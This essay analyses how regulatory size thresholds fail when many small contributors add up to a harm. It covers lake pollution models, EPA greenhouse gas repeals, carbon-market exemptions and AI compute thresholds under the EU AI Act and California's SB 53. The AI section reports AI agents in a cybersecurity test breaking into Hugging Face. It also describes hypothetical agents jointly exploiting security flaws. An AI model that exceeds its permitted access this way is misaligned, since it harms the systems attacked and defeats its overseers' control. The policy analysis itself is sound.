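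That owner may still have a duty to persuade others. In another case, three hikers can save a dehydrated woman only if all three give her their water, and one refuses because he thinks it will only prolong her suffering. If nothing could change his mind, the other two may keep their water. But if one of those two is a doctor who could convince him he is mistaken, the doctor should try. Hindriks concludes that people can have a duty to mobilise others even when they have no duty to contribute directly. So an owner who could persuade three others to treat their waste, or the legislature to require it, may have to try, even though stopping alone would be pointless.

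Kahn reaches a similar position from a different argument. She asks which principles people could reasonably reject, given that some people will always break them, and defends two duties. The first is to work with others to create and maintain an authority that prevents the harm. Depending on what others are doing, this might mean joining a party, protesting or founding a new organisation. The second is a duty of restraint, which applies while a serious harm is close and restraint could still help prevent it.

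Kahn bases the duty of restraint on Nefsky's account of helping rather than on Parfit's group principle of 1984. If only the smallest group able to prevent a harm had to hold back, one person's disobedience would let the harm happen, and who had to make the sacrifice would be partly a matter of luck. A duty that falls on all contributors is more likely to work when some ignore it. Kahn would soften it with exceptions for people in need, much as a city might ban petrol and diesel cars from its centre but let disabled drivers keep using them.

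The duty of restraint lapses once a fair and effective law is in place. People then have to follow the law and make sure the authorities do their job. The original lake law, with its 10-tonne threshold, does not protect the fishery, so it would not release the twenty exempt owners from the duty of restraint. An owner may have a duty to do more than the state will enforce.

### Why responsibility does not settle the matter either

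Responsibility for a harm is also not enough, by itself, to justify legal restriction. Mill thought harm was necessary for interference but not sufficient. A shopkeeper who wins customers from a rival causes the rival a loss, but Mill thought society was better off allowing such competition. *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) likewise treats harm to others as a reason for coercion that other reasons can outweigh.

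Suppose sixteen factories and sixty-seven workshops share the lake, and each workshop discharges 60 kilograms. The total is 100.02 tonnes, so the fishery collapses, and any one workshop could have saved it by stopping. Every workshop owner is therefore as fully responsible as an owner on the seventeen-factory shore. But if permits and inspections cost $1,000 per workshop, regulating all of them would cost $67,000. Requiring one factory to treat its waste would cost $20,000 and reduce the total to 94.02 tonnes.

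Meylan-Stevenson therefore adds a second stage to the test. After showing that a measure would prevent harm, the state must show that the measure is worth its costs, is proportionate and does not fall too heavily on already disadvantaged people. His "ladder" of interventions runs from doing nothing, through monitoring, information and financial incentives, to removing people's choice. A modest risk may justify only the lower rungs.

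A rule must also be enforceable. Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, observe that an environmental agency can often measure the total harm from pollution much more easily than the harm from each polluter. If inspectors on the lake could measure only the total, they would know that somebody had exceeded an allocation of 4.9 tonnes but could not identify the owner responsible.

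### Punishment and other legal duties

How much personal fault the law needs to show depends on what it does to people. Taxes and court orders coerce people, as criminal punishment does, but *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's view that criminal penalties differ from taxation "in kind as well as degree". A criminal conviction condemns the offender and usually brings a serious penalty. It would be unjust to condemn one of the twenty owners for the collapse merely because they belonged to the group that caused it.

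A duty to pay need not carry this condemnation. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, gives the example of a blameless dog owner who should still pay when the dog escapes and ruins a neighbour's washing. Conversely, someone who wrongfully destroys a very valuable art collection may not owe its full price if paying would leave them unable to live or to choose their work.

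Jubb also shows that contributing to a loss does not always create a duty to pay for it. When a new supermarket drives small shops out of business, the customers who switched have all contributed to the shopkeepers' ruin. He thinks that society as a whole should support the shopkeepers through a safety net, rather than making those customers pay. Jubb would make people pay for contributing to a loss only if they could have avoided contributing without much sacrifice, the payment would not cripple them, and the threat of having to pay would not deter people from valuable activities. Doctors who had to pay for every mistake might refuse to attempt risky operations that patients need.

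These limits suggest different standards for different legal duties. If a faulty meter leads an owner to discharge 6 tonnes instead of 4.9, the state can fairly order a repair and charge for the extra waste. It should not send the owner to prison, although some legal systems punish certain kinds of pollution without proof of fault. An owner who knowingly exceeds a fair allocation is at fault even if the fishery survives, so breaching an allocation under Feinberg's scheme can involve the personal fault that punishment requires.

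Reporting duties and permits need less justification than punishment does because they condemn nobody. The legislature could require every factory to report its discharges, including those too small to need a permit, because it needs to know the total. If an owner then falsified a report, a criminal penalty could be fair whether or not the discharges harmed any fish, because the offence would be the owner's deception. A charge also condemns nobody, but one high enough to close a factory restricts its owner as severely as a ban, so it is not proportionate merely because it is a charge.

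## Why regulators exempt small actors, and when the exemption fails

An inspector takes about as long to write and check a permit for a small factory as for a large one, though the small factory has much less waste to cut. A legislature that exempts small actors saves that time but gives up whatever waste they would have cut, even if they could have cut it more cheaply than anyone else.

### What an exemption saves

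Suppose the damage to a lake rises steadily with the total waste. A permit with a yearly inspection costs $5,000 for a factory of any size, and every factory with a permit must halve its waste. Removing a tonne costs $500 and prevents $1,500 of damage, a net gain of $1,000. A factory that discharges 20 tonnes removes 10, so its permit brings a gain of $10,000. A factory that discharges 2 tonnes removes one, so its permit costs five times what it gains. The costs and gains balance at a size of

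permit cost ÷ (fraction cut × net gain per tonne) = $5,000 ÷ (0.5 × $1,000) = 10 tonnes

This calculation gives the wrong answer for a lake with a harm threshold. If one of the twenty factories halves its 6 tonnes of waste, the total falls from 120 tonnes to 117 and the fishery still collapses, so requiring a permit from that factory alone has no benefit. The same is true of each of the others, so a legislature that judged the factories one at a time would exempt them all. But permits for all twenty would together save a fishery worth $1 million. The permits would cost $100,000, and halving the waste would cost about $200,000 more if treating 6 tonnes costs $20,000.

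Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, lists other reasons for exemptions, such as sparing small firms the expense and encouraging new ones to open. Oumarou also compares the annual emissions below which carbon pricing schemes exempt a polluter: 2,500 tonnes in the UK, 5,000 in Beijing, 25,000 in California, Chile, Quebec and Singapore, and 100,000 in Alberta and Mexico. Differences in harm can't explain this fortyfold range, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

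### When an exemption is safe

An exemption is safe if the exempt actors' total, plus what the covered actors still discharge after their cuts, stays below the harm threshold. Let E be the exempt actors' total, C the covered actors' total before any cuts, r the fraction that the covered actors cut, and H the harm threshold. The condition is

E + (1 − r) × C < H

The same law can have very different results on two lakes. Both lakes below have a harm threshold of 100 tonnes and a regulatory threshold of 10 tonnes. One has the twenty factories described earlier, and the other has factories of two sizes.

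| | Mixed shore | Twenty-factory shore |
|---|---|---|
| Covered factories | Five at 20 tonnes | None |
| Exempt factories | Twenty at 2 tonnes | Twenty at 6 tonnes |
| Total before any cuts | 140 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| Total if covered factories halve their waste | 50 + 40 = 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
| Total if covered factories stop completely | 40 tonnes | 120 tonnes |

On the mixed shore, the law exempts four-fifths of the factories and still saves the fishery. Any cut of more than 40% by the five large factories would be enough. The twenty-factory shore has no large factories, so C is zero. Stricter duties for large factories would therefore achieve nothing, and no value of r makes the exemption safe.

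An exemption that is safe when the legislature passes it can also become unsafe later. If four more small factories open on the mixed shore, the total after the cuts is 98 tonnes. A fifth brings it to 100 and the fishery collapses, even though every owner has obeyed the law.

Competition can have the same effect without any new factories. Treatment raises the large factories' costs, so some of their customers may switch to exempt rivals. Suppose a fifth of the large factories' orders move to the small ones, which produce as much waste per order but don't treat it. The large factories' waste falls from 50 tonnes to 40, but the small factories' waste rises from 40 tonnes to 60, which brings the total back to 100 tonnes. A legislature that wants to keep an exemption safe therefore needs to keep measuring what the exempt actors discharge.

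The condition requires a definite harm threshold. If harm increases gradually with emissions, as heat damage does, every exempt tonne may do some damage, and the legislature has to ask whether the exemption saves enough to justify that damage.

### The one percent problem

Companies and governments often ask for an exemption because they contribute only about one percent of the total. In 2011 the legal scholars Kevin Stack and Michael Vandenbergh called this the one percent problem. They accepted that exempting small contributors can be efficient. But when a problem can't be solved without regulating small contributors, a regulator who accepts this argument from each of them can't solve it. They thought the argument is persuasive partly because people tend to ignore small numbers.

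The argument is especially easy to make about climate change because almost any source looks small beside the world's total emissions. Stack and Vandenbergh mainly criticized the US Congress for passing laws and budgets without calculating the emissions they would cause. They proposed that Congress publish the expected emissions from its bills. As a last resort, it would also have to offset any increase with cuts elsewhere, much as its budget rules have required for spending.

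An actor's percentage also depends on what counts as one actor. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put American motor vehicles at 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). A single carmaker's share would be smaller, and a single model's smaller still. If every owner on the twenty-factory shore split their factory into six companies, each of the 120 companies would discharge less than 1% of the total, and the lake would still receive 120 tonnes.

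Small sources can cause most of a problem. Adelman (2014) argues in *Environmental Federalism when Numbers Matter More than Size* that legal scholars have paid too much attention to big industrial polluters. Industry rarely accounts for more than 15% of US emissions of most air pollutants. In 2005, small stationary sources, such as petrol stations, restaurants and paint use, produced 54% of emissions of volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog. Motor vehicles and power stations produced another 38%.

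In California's carbon market, by contrast, an average of about 40% of the firms in Oumarou's data were below the 25,000-tonne cut-off, but they produced only 1.12% of the emissions. Exempting small sources there leaves very few emissions unregulated, while a similar exemption for volatile organic compounds could leave more than half of the total unregulated. In both cases, the number of exempt actors is a poor guide to the damage they cause.

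Regulating small sources directly can be politically impossible. In 1973 the EPA, under a court order, issued a plan that required Los Angeles to cut petrol use by 82% in the smoggiest months. The court order also applied to nineteen other cities. Public opposition was so strong that Congress postponed the clean-air deadlines.

Adelman finds that direct federal rules, including those for motor vehicles, have done more to reduce air pollution than the plans states must write. He attributes this to the federal rules covering a large share of emissions from sources that are relatively easy to control. An emission standard for new cars also avoids much of the cost of regulating small actors, because the regulator can inspect a few manufacturers instead of millions of drivers.

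### Staying under the cut-off

A cut-off gives people near it a reason to stay below it. In Oumarou's model of a carbon charge, a firm above the cut-off pays for all its emissions, including those below the cut-off, plus a fixed cost for measuring and reporting them. At $22 a tonne, which California's average permit price eventually reached, a firm that had to buy all its permits would pay about $550,000 a year as soon as its emissions passed 25,000 tonnes.

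The model divides firms into three groups. The least productive would emit less than 25,000 tonnes anyway, and the most productive earn enough from expanding to pay the charge. Firms in between hold their emissions at the cut-off, though they would produce more without the exemption.

California's records fit this prediction fairly well. Oumarou compared emissions in 2011, before the programme started, with emissions in 2013. In 2013, firms clustered just below the 25,000-tonne cut-off and their number dropped sharply at it. Neither pattern appeared in 2011. A statistical test found a significant break at the cut-off in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021, but in none of the years before the programme.

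New entrants account for most of the cluster. When Oumarou looked only at firms that were already in the 2011 data, the cluster disappeared from the 2013 figures, and the break was statistically significant only in 2017 and 2021. Existing firms may have found it too expensive to replace their equipment. But the data come from a reporting programme, so an old facility that started reporting after 2011 would look like a new one. That could inflate the number of small firms, though it would not obviously produce a sharp drop at exactly 25,000 tonnes.

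The model implies that removing the exemption would raise productivity by 0.2% and output by 0.05% while still meeting the emissions goal, because production would shift to more efficient firms. These gains are small, and the simpler version of the model treats the government's cost of monitoring firms as negligible, even though that cost is one of the main reasons for an exemption.

Staying under a cut-off is sometimes harmless. If the owner of a 20-tonne factory on the mixed shore cuts its waste to 10 tonnes to escape the law, the lake is no worse off, since the law would have required the same cut. But if the owner instead divides the factory on paper between two companies that discharge 10 tonnes each, both are exempt. The factory's waste then returns to 20 tonnes, which raises the lake's total from 90 tonnes to 100 and causes the fishery to collapse.

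The California figures don't separate these responses. A new facility just below the threshold might be a cleaner plant, a plant its owner kept small, or one part of a larger project.

### Adding small contributions together

An aggregation rule adds together several acts or actors before comparing them with a regulatory threshold. Environmental assessment is one way to do this. European law requires governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, but lets them set size cut-offs for many types of project. Ireland set its cut-off for peat extraction at 50 hectares. No peat project had been assessed, although small-scale extraction had become mechanised and was steadily destroying valuable bogs.

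In *Commission v Ireland* (Case C-392/96), the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in 1999. It held that a government exceeds its discretion if it sets cut-offs without considering the cumulative effect of projects, because every project of a certain type might then escape assessment even if together they do significant damage. The law on the twenty-factory shore has the same fault. But an assessment only informs a decision, so a government could study the combined effect of all twenty factories and still let them discharge.

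American law has moved away from requiring agencies to consider the combined effects of projects. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of their decisions. For most of the period since 1978, White House regulations required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions. The White House withdrew the regulations in early 2025.

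In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the required review further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It held that an agency considering an 88-mile railway in Utah didn't have to study the effects of the separate oil wells and refineries that the railway would serve. Agencies may still study such effects, but challengers will find it harder to force them to.

Rules against splitting deal with a different problem, in which one person divides a large transaction into small ones. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and each bank must add together same-day transactions that it knows are for the same person. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived there with $100,000 in cash. After learning about the reporting rules, he went to several banks and bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each.

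No single bank could have seen what Ratzlaf was doing, so having each bank add up his transactions there would not have caught him. Congress had dealt with this in 1986 by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. The Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement later that year. A similar rule on the mixed shore would treat the two 10-tonne companies as one 20-tonne factory. It would not help on the twenty-factory shore, where the owners are independent and nobody has split anything.

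A contribution screen exempts actors according to how much they add to the harm, whatever their size. The Clean Air Act forbids a state from contributing significantly to another state's failure to meet air quality standards. A 2011 EPA rule exempted a state if its pollution added less than 1% of the permitted level in every affected place downwind. For the remaining states, the agency calculated how much pollution each could eliminate at a given cost per ton. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014).

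A 1% screen on the lake would exempt any source that discharges less than 1 tonne. All twenty factories discharge at least that much, so they would still be regulated. But the screen would exempt any number of workshops that discharge 60 kilograms each, and two thousand of those discharge 120 tonnes. The screen is safer for states because there are only fifty of them. If each adds less than 1% of the permitted level in a place, together they add less than half of it.

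A cap limits the total directly. Suppose the lake's legislature issues permits for 98 tonnes and requires every factory to hold a permit for each tonne it discharges. Owners who can cut their waste cheaply will sell permits to owners who can't. A new factory must buy permits from the existing ones, so the total stays at 98 tonnes however many factories open.

California's market works like this for the firms it covers, but the cap doesn't limit firms that emit less than 25,000 tonnes. The exempt firms' share of emissions had reached about 1.5% by 2020, according to Oumarou, so the gap was still small. A trading scheme also requires measuring each covered firm's emissions, which is one of the costs an exemption is meant to save.

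Lawmakers can also give small actors lighter duties instead of exempting them. In 1980, US rules exempted most businesses that produced less than 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month. Congress decided in 1984 to extend the rules to those that produced more than 100 kilograms. These smaller producers must handle their waste safely, but they may generally store it for 180 days, while large producers have 90. Federal rules also don't require them to file the detailed reports that large producers submit every two years. On the lake, a small factory might only have to report its discharges and follow a standard method of treatment.

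### When the cut-off is too low

A cut-off can also be too low for the harm in question. The Clean Air Act requires permits for industrial sites that emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year of an air pollutant, depending on the programme and the type of site. Those figures suit pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, because few small businesses emit that much of them. But many ordinary buildings emit more than 100 tons of carbon dioxide a year just from heating. EPA warned in 2008 that regulating greenhouse gases under the Act could mean regulating apartment buildings, large homes, schools and hospitals.

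The Supreme Court considered the problem in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). Its opinion repeated the EPA's estimates of what would happen if the statutory cut-offs applied to greenhouse gases:

| | Without greenhouse gases | With greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
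| Sites that need an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered sites would also have had to spend $147 billion on permits, or about $24,000 each. To avoid this, the EPA had raised the cut-off for greenhouse gases to as much as 100,000 tons. The Court held that an agency can't rewrite figures Congress put in a statute. But it let the EPA impose greenhouse gas limits on sites that already needed permits for other pollutants.

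Those sites produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, so all the others produced at most 17%. The case for an exemption is strongest in situations like this, where covering millions of other sites would have been very expensive for a modest gain. The remaining 17% can still matter, though. If the country needed to cut these emissions by 90%, shutting down every covered site would not be enough.

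### The EPA's reversal on greenhouse gases

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate emissions from new vehicles if it finds that they contribute to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. In its 2009 endangerment finding, the agency decided that greenhouse gases from vehicles met this test. It accepted that their 4.3% of world greenhouse gas emissions was a smaller share than it would usually require for local pollution. But because so many sources contribute to climate change, it held that each must "do their part", however small its share. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

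The agency began to reconsider in March 2025, complaining in its press release that the finding relied on "some mysterious amount above zero". Columbia Law School's *Attribution Science and EPA's Reconsideration of the GHG Endangerment Finding* (2025) replied that researchers can now estimate the damage from particular sources, and that the case for endangerment had grown much stronger since 2009.

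The final rule of February 2026 did not rest on a new scientific finding. EPA gave three main grounds for withdrawing the 2009 finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It argued that the relevant part of the Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to decide the country's response to climate change. It also argued that regulating vehicles is futile, because even ending all their emissions would have only trivial effects. The agency estimated these reductions in warming and sea-level rise:

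| | If all US vehicle emissions ended | If they fell by half |
|---|---|---|
| Warming avoided by 2050 | 0.013 °C | 0.007 °C |
| Warming avoided by 2100 | 0.037 °C | 0.019 °C |
| Sea-level rise avoided by 2100 | 1.4 cm | 0.7 cm |

EPA called all these effects de minimis. It pointed out that global temperature readings varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the effect that ending all vehicle emissions would have by 2100. It concluded that emissions don't "contribute" to a danger if eliminating them would make no material difference to it.

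The comparison with temperature readings is weak because a change too small to distinguish from year-to-year variation can still be real. The agency's own model predicts that the vehicles' emissions will make the world warmer, so this is not a case of overdetermination. The agency is relying on the effect being small compared with the whole problem, which Venkatesh lists as a bad argument.

The agency also said that courts and regulators have consistently treated effects of 1% as de minimis, and that halving vehicle emissions would have an effect of about that size. By its own figures, halving them would avoid about 1.5% of the warming it projects between 2027 and 2100, and ending them would avoid about 3%. Roughly thirty-five sources as large as all US vehicles would account for all of that warming, and a regulator who followed this reasoning could dismiss each one.

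The precedents EPA cites don't show that a regulator may exempt every contributor to a harm that consists almost entirely of small contributions. *EME Homer* concerned a screen that exempted the smallest contributors while making others cut their pollution. Other cases concern consumer confusion over trademarks and the number of uninjured people in a class action.

Eliminating US vehicle emissions would reduce warming by an estimated 0.037 °C even if other countries cut nothing, since the estimate leaves other emissions unchanged. This weakens the further contrast EPA draws with ordinary air pollution, where American standards improve health whatever other countries do. The reduction would still solve very little of the problem on its own.

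The agency's argument about cost is better. It says the standards would cost trillions of dollars for a negligible benefit, and a regulation can be unreasonable if its costs far exceed its benefits. But we can't judge the benefit from the size of the temperature change, because a few hundredths of a degree worldwide could do a great deal of damage or fairly little. The agency also expressly did not rely on its own cost-benefit analysis to justify the repeal.

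The agency has since extended the argument to power stations. In September 2026 it repealed most of the limits on their carbon emissions it had set in 2024, mainly because it considered the required technology too expensive and unavailable at the necessary scale. It also proposed to repeal the remaining greenhouse gas limits, partly on the ground that ending all carbon dioxide emissions from US power stations would have "no meaningful effect" on the climate (EPA, 2026). Power generation is the second-largest source of US greenhouse gas emissions, according to ABC News' *What to know as EPA announces repeal of power plant emissions limits* (2026), so the agency has now judged two of the country's largest sources separately and found each too small to matter.

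### The lawsuits

A coalition of 17 health and environmental groups challenged the vehicle repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 18 February 2026. Eighteen young activists filed a separate challenge the same day, and states and cities later joined the litigation. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported another lawsuit in June accusing the EPA of not following the proper procedures.

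The futility argument has become part of the dispute over procedure. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal, quotes a July motion by many of the challengers. They objected that the EPA had originally based its futility argument on a draft report by a group of climate sceptics, then relied instead in the final rule on a new analysis whose methods and data it had not previously disclosed. They asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. Menton regards the motion as a delaying tactic.

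The government's position may also conflict with its argument in another case. Boulder, Colorado, is suing fossil-fuel companies for their contribution to climate change, and the companies, with the Justice Department's support, have asked the Supreme Court to stop the lawsuit. Chemnick (2026) explains in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* that the department argued that state courts must not displace the EPA as the main domestic regulator of greenhouse gases, while the EPA was preparing to say that it had no authority to regulate them.

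The Justice Department can still argue that the Constitution reserves the issue for the federal government, whether or not it acts. But if both positions succeeded, the EPA could not limit these emissions, and cities such as Boulder could not recover damages for them in state courts.

States and advocacy groups have separately challenged the repeal of the power station limits in the Washington, D.C., appeals court. Johansson (2026) reports in *GHG Standards Repeal* that the court had not issued a final decision on either repeal as of 8 December 2026.

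## Compute and capability thresholds for AI

AI laws also exempt small actors, but they usually base the exemption on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer that keeps each of its models below the cut-off has few or no duties, no matter how many other developers do the same.

The twenty factories are dangerous because their waste adds up. AI might do harm in that way, but also through one exceptionally capable model or one careless developer among many careful ones. A compute threshold works much better against some of these dangers than others.

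### How developers count compute

In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives developers two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used × training time

Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 104 days, perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The other method starts from the model's design. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For most language models,

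training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, shows why lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure. The law, as quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires the department to recommend each year whether to change the cut-offs. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on all three. A capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or duties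 apply to a model, does badly on the first because nobody can test a model before it exists.

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason longer before it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and deciding on safeguards only after that.

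### What the laws add together

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing them for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model is in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the cut-off. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is evidence of it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million.

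The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the model's provider if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The one-third rule applies only to outside companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that anything the original developer later does to its own model, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), counts as part of the same model. An outside company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own changes.

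This rule applies the one-third cut-off to each company's changes separately. If three companies successively retrain a model, each using a quarter of its original training compute, they add three-quarters in total, but none of them exceeds the cut-off. A single company that did the same work would become a provider.

California's threshold is ten times higher. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any compute the developer uses for fine-tuning or other substantial changes. A "frontier developer" is one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute on such a model. The strictest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the revenue test was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.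 A later Assembly analysis records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

Because California adds affiliates' revenue, a company can't stay under the revenue threshold by moving its sales to a subsidiary, as a factory owner might by dividing a plant on paper. But the law doesn't add together the compute used by independent companies. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another continues the training with the same amount, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, yet neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer.

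| Rule | Cut-off | What the rule adds together | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | All the developer's training of one model | The developer's other models |
| EU rule for outside companies | A third of the original compute | One company's changes to one model | Other companies' changes |
| California, frontier developer | 10^26 FLOP | The developer's training and fine-tuning of one model | Its other models and other companies' work |
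| California, large frontier developer | The same, plus $500 million in revenue | Revenue of the developer and its affiliates | Money from investors |

A company could train twenty models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and none of them would be a frontier model under California's definition. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but sold nothing is not a large frontier developer, however big its model is.

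New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California's law inspired the other two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports, though, that New York's law, the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. Like California, New York puts duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

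### Harm from the most capable model

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways people's efforts can combine. In his example, each citizen of a round island builds the sea wall along their own slice of the coast. The island floods if the lowest stretch of wall is too low, so one lazy citizen can undo everyone else's work. In other cases, the result depends on the total of everyone's efforts, or only on the best one. Harms from AI can depend on developers in the same three ways.

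Some harms may require an ability that only the most advanced models have. Suppose a model can help a terrorist design a new pathogen only if its developer trained it with at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and only four companies can afford to do that. A cut-off of 10^26 FLOP covers all four. Exempting all other developers then doesn't reduce safety, even if there are thousands of them, because their weaker models can't provide this help even when combined.

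California wrote its law mainly for dangers like this. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". An attack with the pathogen would qualify. Responsibility is also relatively simple to assign, because the attack would not have happened without that model, unless the terrorist could have used a rival's model just as well.

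### Harm from the total

Other harms could come from many ordinary systems. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic disruption reinforce one another and gradually weaken a society's institutions. Eventually the society collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

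On this account, society has a harm threshold like the lake's, though nobody knows where it is. A company that runs a few thousand fake accounts to promote a product does little damage to public trust. If ten thousand companies do the same, people may stop believing anything they read online, and no single company could restore trust by stopping. A per-model cut-off would exempt all ten thousand if their models were small. If they all rented one large model, the law would cover its developer but might not cover the companies using it.

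California's single-incident rule leaves out this kind of harm even when a covered company causes it. If a large developer's chatbot gave sixty people fatally bad medical advice in unrelated conversations, the death toll would exceed the law's threshold for a catastrophe, but the deaths probably wouldn't count as a single incident.

Capabilities, like harms, might add up across AI agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised AI agents that trade tasks and tools. For example, one agent might find a company's security flaws, a second might write software to exploit them, and a third might handle the payments. Each agent could be well below any capability threshold and belong to a different developer. Tomasev and colleagues therefore propose testing each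 model and also governing the markets where agents trade, with measures such as audits and reputation systems.

A group of agents can also consist of many copies of one model. Training compute is counted once, however many copies the developer runs. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, while training on one takes about 6, so the compute that trained the 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens could also generate about 45 trillion. That is enough for roughly 50,000 copies to each write 100 tokens a second continuously for the 104 days that the training took. The real number would be lower because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text. But even if a model is harmless as a single assistant, thousands of copies working together could do things that its developer never tested.

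In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California told reporters that the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold depends on how serious an incident is, so a lower compute cut-off would not necessarily have made the break-in reportable. But if many break-ins each fall short of the reporting threshold, the state may never learn how many there have been.

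### Harm from the least careful developer

A third kind of harm happens as soon as any one developer fails. If fifty developers have models that could help design the pathogen and forty-nine block dangerous requests, the terrorist will use the fiftieth. If that developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't take them back.

A cut-off can exempt a developer that poses a serious risk. Smaller developers usually have fewer safety staff and less money to lose in court, although some may be very careful. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings for SB 53, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. Newsom had warned earlier, when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller,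 specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

The number of exempt developers matters as well as their carelessness. Suppose five large developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year, and a hundred exempt developers each have a 0.1% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (0.99^5 × 0.999^100) ≈ 14%

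A law that reduced each large developer's risk by four-fifths would lower the total risk only to about 10%, because most of the remaining risk comes from the exempt developers. If a reckless newcomer with a 10% risk of its own then joined the exempt developers, the total would rise to about 19%, higher than before the law.

The developer at fault can't use the inefficacy objection if the other developers' safeguards would have stopped the attack, because its model was then necessary for the harm. The law exempted this developer because it was small, but a developer's size doesn't measure how much damage its model could do.

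As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reproduce a dangerous capability that first appeared in the most capable model, so the risk can come to depend on the least careful developer. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the ability to design pathogens that first took 2 × 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 after eight months, and a developer could then offer it without exceeding California's threshold. After about 35 months it would take 10^25.

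A fixed compute cut-off therefore covers a given danger only for a while. At that rate, choosing 10^25 instead of 10^26 keeps developers with the same capability under the law for about 27 months longer. The lower cut-off also covers many models with no dangerous ability, which was the subject of the main dispute of late 2026.

### The dispute over 10^25

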